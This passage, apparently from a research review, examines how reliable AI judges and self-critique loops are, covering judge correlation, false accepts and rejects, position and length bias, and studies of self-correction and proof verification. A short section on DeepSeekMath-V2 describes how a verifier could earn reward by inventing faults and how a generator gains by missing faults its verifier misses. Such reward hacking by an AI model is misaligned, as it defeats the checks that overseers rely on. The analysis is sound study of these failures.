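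More recent panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, then k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the nine judges, this gives a ρ of about 0.39, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that averaging different judges' scores when selecting proofs generally failed to beat the best single judge.

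### Difficulty, generator strength and model family

A judge's error rates also depend on what it is judging. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both generators and judges on about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, but how often they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend. A likely reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct solution that disagrees. This is a problem for a revision loop, because the judge is most likely to reject correct drafts on the problems where they are hardest to produce.

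The strength of the generator mainly affects false accepts. In maths, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3 32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution from the stronger model, J would be only 0.17. Zhou and colleagues used the same problems for every generator, so easier problems don't explain the difference. In the cases they examined, strong models carried an early mistake consistently through the solution, while weak models contradicted themselves.

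This resembles the pattern in test suites, where stronger models' wrong programs pass more often. With a judge that gives scores, resetting the pass threshold can partly correct the problem, which isn't an option with a test suite. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9, about what chance would give. So anyone who adds a stronger reviser to a loop should reset the threshold, or at least measure f again. The comparison covers only two generators from one family, and we don't know whether resetting works as well when the gap between generators is larger.

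A stronger judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, which corresponds to J = 0.3. GPT-4o was also little better than Qwen2.5 7B at filtering the output of strong generators. These models are now old, and current ones find many of the same problems easy. But generators have improved too, so current judges may have the same difficulty with harder problems and stronger generators.

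Judges do better when they differ from the model they judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured each judge by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of accepted answers − accuracy of the generator

The predicted gain is the most that unlimited resampling with the judge could add. In a test of this measure on 144 pairs of generator and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem, the pairs with higher predicted gains improved more.

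Judges from a different family than the generator gave the largest gains, and models judging their own answers gave the smallest. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from others. Family is only a rough guide to similarity, so Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the models' solutions. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, even across families.

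They interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. A simpler explanation is that similar models have the same gaps in knowledge, so a judge can't recognise a mistake it would make itself. Either would produce the correlation, and both are reasons to choose a judge unlike the reviser.

Gains were also higher on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school-level or competition maths than on questions about facts. A filled-in Sudoku grid is much quicker to check than to produce, but checking a claim about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as making it.

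### Length, position and style

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with correctness. Position is the simplest to measure, because researchers can show a judge two answers and then swap them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested several judges this way. When asked about overall quality, the judges preferred whichever answer came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders in 5.4%.

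Position bias can be far stronger when the task is too hard for the judge. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a Lean proof that compiles and one that doesn't, so an exact checker had already determined which was valid. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85% of the time when the valid proof came first and 70% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 60% of pairs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to write Lean proofs, scored 95% and 10%, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of content. GPT-4o slightly favoured the second proof.

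A loop with a keep-best rule compares the old draft with the revision every round. If the prompt always shows the old draft first, a judge that favors the first option will tend to keep it even when the revision is better. If the prompt shows the revision first, the judge will tend to accept it even when it is worse. Asking in both orders and replacing the old draft only when the revision wins both times avoids the second problem, but it requires an extra call and makes the loop more likely to keep the old draft.

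Length has a similar effect. When *PRIMEAPE*'s human annotators rated two answers as equal and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. People like longer answers too, so a judge's preference is more informative when compared with theirs. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. Length bias is common but not universal. It is a particular risk in revision, because a reviser can easily respond to criticism by adding text.

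Long wrong proofs were among the hardest cases in *FormalRewardBench*. When each was paired with a valid proof, five models trained as judges chose the valid one in both orders for only 0–22% of pairs, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. Position bias can't fully explain the five models' low scores, because they scored 80–100% when the wrong answer was Python code instead of a Lean proof. But Ulusan and colleagues didn't test shorter versions of the long proofs with the same errors, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of a well-hidden mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the long wrong proofs, which may have made them easier or harder for it to judge.

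*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its benchmark covers 12 types of bias and counts only cases that the judge originally got right, so a judge that was confused from the start doesn't look biased.

Preference for a judge's own style is harder to establish. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges on tasks with images and text, found that models tended to score their own responses higher than other models' responses, but some of those responses may have deserved the higher scores. The result from Lu and colleagues is better evidence because they knew which answers were wrong, and judges still accepted more of these wrong answers when the solutions resembled the judges' own.

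### A separate judge inside a loop

The studies above mostly measure single verdicts. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) uses judges in a full revision loop. A judge, usually the stronger model, marks each step of a solution as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and explains what to change. A reviser then writes a new solution from the old one and the critique. The loop stops when the judge finds no errors or after a set maximum of one to four rounds.

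The table shows accuracy for the eight combinations of models and task outside coding. GPQA here means the 198-question Diamond set, and AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems.

| Task | Judge and reviser | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, high and low effort | 87.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| GPQA | GLM-5.1 and Nemotron 3 Super | 56.6% | 57.1% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
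| GPQA | Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | 67.7% | 63.1% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| AIME | GPT-5.4 Nano, high and low effort | 63.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| AIME | GLM-5.1 and Nemotron 3 Super | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| AIME | Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B | 50.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| AIME | GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

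By Chen's count, only 2 of 11 configurations never lost accuracy from one round to the next. These were GPT-5.4 Nano and the GPT-OSS pair on AIME, both shown in the table. Chen does not count a twelfth configuration, GPT-5.4 Mini on coding problems, whose accuracy rose from 38.5% to 50.0% and never fell between rounds. Accuracy fell at some point in the other three coding configurations.

The count may make the loops look less stable than they are. Each figure comes from a single run, and three of the nine configurations that fell did so only once, by one question. One of these was GPT-5.4 on GPQA, which still gained 7 points over the four rounds. Other falls are harder to dismiss, such as the Gemma pair's loss of 11 questions on GPQA in the fourth round.

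It is less clear how much the loop improves on the model working alone. Chen lists an unaided score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4, but gives the same score for high and low effort, which suggests it doesn't come from a matched run. If it were comparable, the first revision would have lowered the score by about 5 points, and the whole loop would have raised it by only 2.

The baseline for GPT-5.4 Nano on AIME is even more doubtful. Chen lists 26.7% for the model alone and 88.9% for a majority vote over five of its answers. If each answer is right 26.7% of the time on average, at least one of five independent answers would be right on at most 79% of problems, so the vote couldn't be expected to reach 88.9%. So the reported 63-point gain from the loop is probably far too high.

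Chen gives three causes for the falls. The first is over-correction, where the judge criticises a correct step and the reviser changes it, which is a false reject followed by a break. The second is compounding errors. The reviser samples a new solution each round, so it can introduce mistakes even when the critique is right, and these accumulate. The third is critique drift, where the feedback becomes uninformative once a solution is nearly correct. All three are plausible, but Chen doesn't measure how often each occurs. Random variation between runs is a fourth possible cause, and the most likely one for the one-question falls.

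Detailed feedback could reduce the first two problems by showing the reviser what to leave alone. In one of Chen's examples, a solution counted a boundary case twice in its fifth step. A critique of the final answer alone suggested a different way of counting, and the reviser threw out a sound method and made a new error. The step-by-step critique confirmed the first four steps and included an instruction to subtract 1 in the fifth, which fixed the answer.

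The wider evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On GPQA, with the same GPT-5.4 judge, critiques of the final answer scored 86.4% and step-by-step critiques scored 94.9%. But Chen picked the best of four round limits for the step-by-step loop after seeing the results. With one round, that loop scored 87.9%, only three questions more than critiques of the final answer.

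## Self-critique, before and after training

A self-critique loop is easy to build because it needs no tests, formal specification or second model. But the model gets no new information after the request, so the loop can only help if the model is better at noticing or repairing a fault than at avoiding it. In 2023 two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether language models could do this, partly because they used different tasks and partly because of how they ran the comparison.

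### Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, with up to four rounds of revision. Their prompts included examples of feedback that named a specific fault and proposed a specific change. For a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback was that the loop was slow and the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better. The table shows each model's score before and after refinement.

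| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| School-level maths | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
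| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The average gain is about 19 points, but the scores measure different things. For dialogue, each version's score is the share of head-to-head comparisons it won. GPT-4's refined replies won about three-quarters of them, where an even contest would give each version 50%. For maths, the score is the share of problems solved, which refinement barely changed.

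ChatGPT's critiques show why. Its critique was "everything looks good" on 94% of the maths problems, although only about 75% of its answers were correct, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose to more than 5 points. The models could therefore repair some mistakes that they had failed to find themselves.

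On the other tasks, specific critiques helped. With ChatGPT, sentiment reversal scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller for code speed (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8). Most of the improvement came in the first round or two. Scores for writing with required concepts, averaged over the three models, rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds. Acronyms sometimes got worse between rounds because a revision improved one quality, such as relevance, but weakened another.

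### With and without the correct answers

Other papers from the same period had reported large gains on reasoning from self-critique. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which gave the loop an exact checker. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without access to the correct answers, for up to two rounds.

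| Model and task | First answer | Stopping when correct | No outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain in the third column becomes a loss in the fourth. The gains on multiple-choice questions are also less impressive than they look. On CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question, a program that ruled out GPT-3.5's wrong answers and guessed twice among the remaining four options would fix half of them. That would give about 88%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

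A later experiment shows the same effect. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, compared three rounds of Reflexion with the best of three fresh samples, using correct answers to judge both. On three sets of maths problems, Reflexion's advantage ranged from about −2 to +5 points across three models. It was 9 to 11 points on coin-flip puzzles, which have yes-or-no answers, so telling a model that its answer is wrong reveals the correct one.

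Self-correction without outside help sometimes worked. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Christina invites 16 people to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave $18. Asked to find problems with its answer, it identified the error and corrected the total to $24. But over the whole test, GPT-3.5 changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

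The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the model. With a neutral prompt, which said the answer could be correct or incorrect, Llama 2 70B fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90%, which is three questions out of 200. With another prompt, its score fell by only one question. So the results are strong evidence that self-critique didn't help GPT-4 Turbo, but weak evidence that it hurt. GPT-4 Turbo may also have started above its fixed point, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

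Huang and colleagues had a different objection to Self-Refine. On the task with 20–30 required concepts, the original first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. When they reran this with a newer version of ChatGPT, it scored 53.0 before refinement and 61.1 after. When they added the full requirement to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and refinement lowered this to 75.1. Much of the original gain therefore came from giving the model the instructions late. The objection covers only this task, though it might also apply to some of the other six.

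They also asked for comparisons that use the same amount of compute. In a debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### The same model with self-critique or a sound checker

The most direct comparison comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They chose problems that a short program can check and that have too many possible answers for elimination to work:

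- In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it must plan a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the names of actions and objects disguised.

GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds. Each prompt contained all the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In one version, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own answers. In the other, a checker judged them and reported either just "wrong", the first error, or every error. Stechly and colleagues also tried repeating the original question, with no history or criticism, until the checker accepted an answer.

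| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker, "wrong" only | Checker, first error | Checker, all errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

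Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, and there it helped less than any version of the checker. A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts explains much of this pattern.

| Task | False-accept rate f | False-reject rate r | Discrimination J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Graph colouring | 0.07 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

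In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop discarded nearly all its correct drafts and continued until it timed out. GPT-4's verdicts were right 72% of the time, less than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting everything. The false rejections alone shouldn't have reduced accuracy to 2%, because starting afresh in every round would have left about 16% of the final drafts correct. The history of rejected attempts and false complaints must have made GPT-4's answers worse.

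Bad critiques probably mattered in the Game of 24 too. GPT-4's verdicts there were fairly good, yet it solved only 3 puzzles with self-critique, compared with 36 when a checker reported only "wrong". If the successful revisions were spread evenly over the rounds, a false-accept rate of 10% would have prevented about half of them, and false rejects a few more. The gap is larger than that, so either GPT-4 accepted more wrong answers inside the loop than in the separate test, or its critiques made its revisions worse. Stechly and colleagues found that its critiques tended to suggest incorrect solutions. In graph colouring, they mentioned connections that didn't exist.

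The paper concludes that the amount of detail in the feedback made little difference. This holds for three of the tasks, where scores for different kinds of feedback are within four points of each other. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, which is too large a difference to be noise and was also better than drawing 25 fresh samples. The same kind of feedback didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, where the names were disguised, which suggests that detail helps only when the reviser understands the problem well enough to use it.

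On the other tasks, fresh sampling with 25 attempts did about as well as revision or better. Allowing the extra attempts is fair because each sample uses a short prompt, while revision prompts grow with every round. Most of the benefit came from making many guesses and reliably recognising a correct one. A majority vote over 15 answers, with no checker, barely improved on a single attempt.

### Conditions for self-correction

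A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues makes it possible to reconcile most of these results. It sorts experiments by two questions. The first is whether the loop uses only information that would be available in practice, which rules out using correct answers to decide when to stop. The second is whether the first draft is as good as the model could produce with the same instructions and tools, which rules out the weak prompt in the concept-writing task.

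Among experiments that met both conditions, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself worked, except on tasks with unusual features, such as answers that split into parts the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, or when developers had fine-tuned the model on a large amount of correction data. They identified the feedback step as the bottleneck. They left open whether self-correction beats other uses of the same computing power, because few papers had compared it with strong alternatives.

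### Training a model to criticise its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find faults in mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. Before this training, their proof generator could improve a proof in response to outside criticism, but when asked to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

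Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and predicted the score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its prediction and s is the mathematicians' score.

A verifier can earn this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the faults. A reviser that tried to fix invented faults might damage sound parts of the proof. So Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They trained it on mathematicians' grades of the verifier's critiques. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score with invented faults earned little reward.

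The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Because the verifier had been trained to raise those ratings, the increase shows that the training met its target, but only suggests that mathematicians would find fewer invented faults in the critiques.

The final step was to train the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Provided the output had the required format, its reward was

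R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of its written assessment. A worthless proof that the generator presents as perfect earns nothing. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can earn 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore does best by finding faults and fixing them before it finishes, and otherwise by admitting them.

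Under this formula, though, an assessment counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier, so when the verifier misses a fault, the generator gets a higher reward for missing it too. Shao and colleagues tried to limit this by improving the verifier as the generator improved. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported, and trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

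The refinement test used 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In each of 32 runs per problem, the model wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or had made eight attempts. Average proof quality rose substantially with the number of attempts allowed, and the proofs that the model rated highest were much better than average. However, the paper's own verifier graded these proofs, by majority vote over 32 readings. The generator had been trained to satisfy this verifier, so some of the measured improvement could come from faults that neither could detect. The same verifier graded the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems.

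Mathematicians graded the model's competition solutions. It fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where it scored 118 out of 120. Experts also graded its proofs for the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench. It beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal IMO system on the basic half and came close to it on the advanced half.

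The competition results came from a much larger search than the eight-attempt loop. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and read each one 64 times. In each of up to 16 rounds, it then paired the 64 best proofs with eight critiques each, which gave 512 revised proofs. The search stopped early if a proof passed all 64 readings.

These results are good evidence that the trained self-assessment was useful. All 20 problems that experts marked as fully solved had proofs that passed every reading, and on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own work. The results don't show how much the revision contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't report the same search with fresh proofs instead of revised ones.

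The result also fits the earlier failures better than it might seem to. The final model critiques its own work without outside help, but it learned to do so from mathematicians' scores, so outside information entered during training instead of during the loop.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Removing that outside information makes the gains smaller. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained models using only unlabelled problems and the models' own verdicts. The problems were logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to four rounds. Whenever a model rejected an answer and accepted its revision, the researchers trained it to prefer the revision. They then tested the models on new puzzles, allowing one attempt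 at each, to measure what the models had learned from their own revisions rather than the effect of revising while answering.

The table compares this with training on the model's verdicts about separate answers, with no revision, and with one round of training on correct labels. All figures are for Gemma 3 models.

| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts, no revision | Own revisions | Correct labels |
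|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Revision did not improve the smallest model. The 8.4% in the next column isn't much better, because it comes from the best of four settings and the other three lowered accuracy. The larger models improved with revision, and the 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched the result of training on correct labels. That comparison slightly favors self-critique, since the labels were used for only one round. A second round with labels, on harder puzzles, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.6% to 53.3%.

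The error rates explain the difference between model sizes. On a balanced set of 100 answers, the smallest model accepted 16 of 50 correct answers and 15 of 50 wrong ones, so its J was 0.02. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 correct and 21 wrong answers, for a J of 0.10, which was a weak but real signal and enough to start training. After one round of training on its own verdicts, without revision, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong answers, and its J rose to 0.44.

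Revision itself also worked better in the larger model. In a sample of 100 training puzzles, one revision by the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27 of 41 wrong answers and broke 12 of 59 correct ones. The smallest model broke correct answers nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones, particularly on harder puzzles.

Training the 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts made it more likely to give answers it could already find, but didn't enable it to solve many new puzzles. After three rounds, it solved 44.1% of puzzles in one attempt, up from 31.0%. With 32 attempts per puzzle, it solved 78.8% at least once, compared with 78.0% before training. The gains were also smaller when Qi and colleagues trained it on a broad collection of reasoning problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K didn't rise.

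### Tests on more recent models

Developers now train most models on reasoning, so the 2023 results may no longer apply, even to models with no special training in self-critique. The evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark in 2025, found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the paper covers methods that use outside tools or fine-tuning as well as pure self-critique. Further correction took reasoning models much longer and helped them little, probably because they already check and revise their work before answering. Asking a model to reason step by step was competitive with the correction methods and more efficient.

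The broadest recent test is *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, from September 2026, which covers 29 open-weight models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The table shows six cases the paper presents as representative.

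| Model | Task | Before | Fix rate a | Break rate b | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 0.207 | 0.014 | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 0.350 | 0.054 | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 0.350 | 0.191 | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 0.481 | 0.042 | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 0.401 | 0.033 | 77.8% |
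| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 0.265 | 0.034 | 71.5% |

The last three are reasoning models, and they combine substantial fix rates with low break rates. This is encouraging, but three chosen examples can't establish a trend. The largest gain, from Llama 3.1 8B, is the least convincing because the model starts at 17.4% on GSM8K, while the similar Llama 3 8B scored 71% in Yang and colleagues' tests. The prompt or the program's method of extracting answers probably lowered its first score, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the concept-writing task.

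Token limits can also distort these measurements. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers on GSM8K but made 31 correct ones wrong. About half of its first attempts hit the token limit before it finished reasoning, so a second attempt may have helped partly by giving it more tokens to reason with.

In a test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five versions of the revision prompt lowered average accuracy, but the neutral version lowered it least. With more forceful instructions to change the answer, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones rose by more.

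Stronger models may also have less to gain from self-critique. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. Li attributes this to strong models making deeper errors. A selection effect would produce the same pattern, because the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard.

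*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer reasoning during self-correction was correlated with lower accuracy, though harder questions could cause both. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task, since models can assess whether an answer meets explicit constraints or is consistent. That would fit Self-Refine's gains on writing that had to include given concepts.

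None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models are much better at mathematics and code, and they may be better judges of their own work, but the results for smaller models can't show whether they are.

### Text that stops changing

Repeated self-revision of prose usually settles quickly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. They turned off its separate reasoning step and gave it only the title and the latest version each time. They measured change as the edit distance (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one version into the next) divided by the length of the longer version.

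At temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable next token, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract came back unchanged at least once, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, which makes the output more varied, 94% did so, after an average of 4.7 rounds. The average change in round t, counting from zero, closely followed the curve

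Δ_t ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The first term shrinks by about 60% per round. The second is a floor of small edits, such as punctuation changes, that continue after the text has otherwise settled.

At temperature 0, a text that one round leaves unchanged should stay the same in every later round, but GPT-5.5 still altered 4 of the 50 abstracts in the last round. Commercial models aren't perfectly deterministic even at this setting, so one unchanged round doesn't guarantee that the text has stopped changing.

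The prompt may account for much of the stability, because it included instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. The abstracts had also already been edited and published. With a rough draft, or a prompt that required improvements every time, the text might take longer to settle or might never settle.

Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to check whether the text had improved as well as settled. For 10 of the abstracts, the model compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision, and scored each out of five. It chose the tenth revision every time.

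| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| First revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Tenth revision | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Gemini, a model from another developer, also judged GPT-5.5's edits favorably. It took no part in the revisions, so the result doesn't come from a loop optimizing for its own judge, which can raise essay scores while quality falls. There were no human ratings, so the result doesn't show that readers would agree.

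Most of the editing happened in the first round, yet the conciseness and style scores rose more between the first revision and the tenth than between the original and the first revision. The more likely explanation is that the judge, which saw the three versions together, used the scores to rank them, though the small late edits might have been unusually valuable. If the judge always saw the versions in order, position bias could also have favoured the last one.

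The fidelity scores are even less informative. Every version received full marks, which could mean either that GPT-5.5 preserved the meaning perfectly or that Gemini couldn't detect subtle changes to a technical claim. Planting a few such changes in the abstracts would have shown which was true.

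## Why revision fails even when the feedback is correct

In a self-critique loop, a bad result can come from the critique or from the revision, and the final score doesn't show which. Researchers can isolate the revision step by using feedback that is always right and stopping at the first draft that passes. The result then depends only on the quality of the first drafts and how often a revision fixes a failed draft.

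### Nineteen models with exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran this kind of loop with 19 models. They used three families of writing task that a short program can check, with 480 cases each:

- In exact-length tasks, the text must have a given number of words, from 10 to 500, and contain three to five required words or phrases.
- In lexical tasks, given words must appear, in some cases at a set position or at the end of a set sentence.
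- In compositional tasks, the text must have a given number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

After each draft, the program lists every remaining violation. For an exact-length task, it gives the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model gets up to eight revisions, and its prompt contains all its earlier drafts and the feedback on them. The table shows the share of cases that ten of the models had solved by the end.

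| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
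| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 10.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two strongest models have essentially solved these tasks, and on exact length they did so by revising. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got the length right in only 5.2% of its first drafts. The ranking of the weaker models is less predictable. Llama 3.1 8B has the same mean as models many times its size, and Qwen3.7 Plus trails Llama 3.1 70B by 45 points on exact length but leads it by 22 on lexical tasks. A fix rate measured on one kind of constraint can be badly wrong for another.

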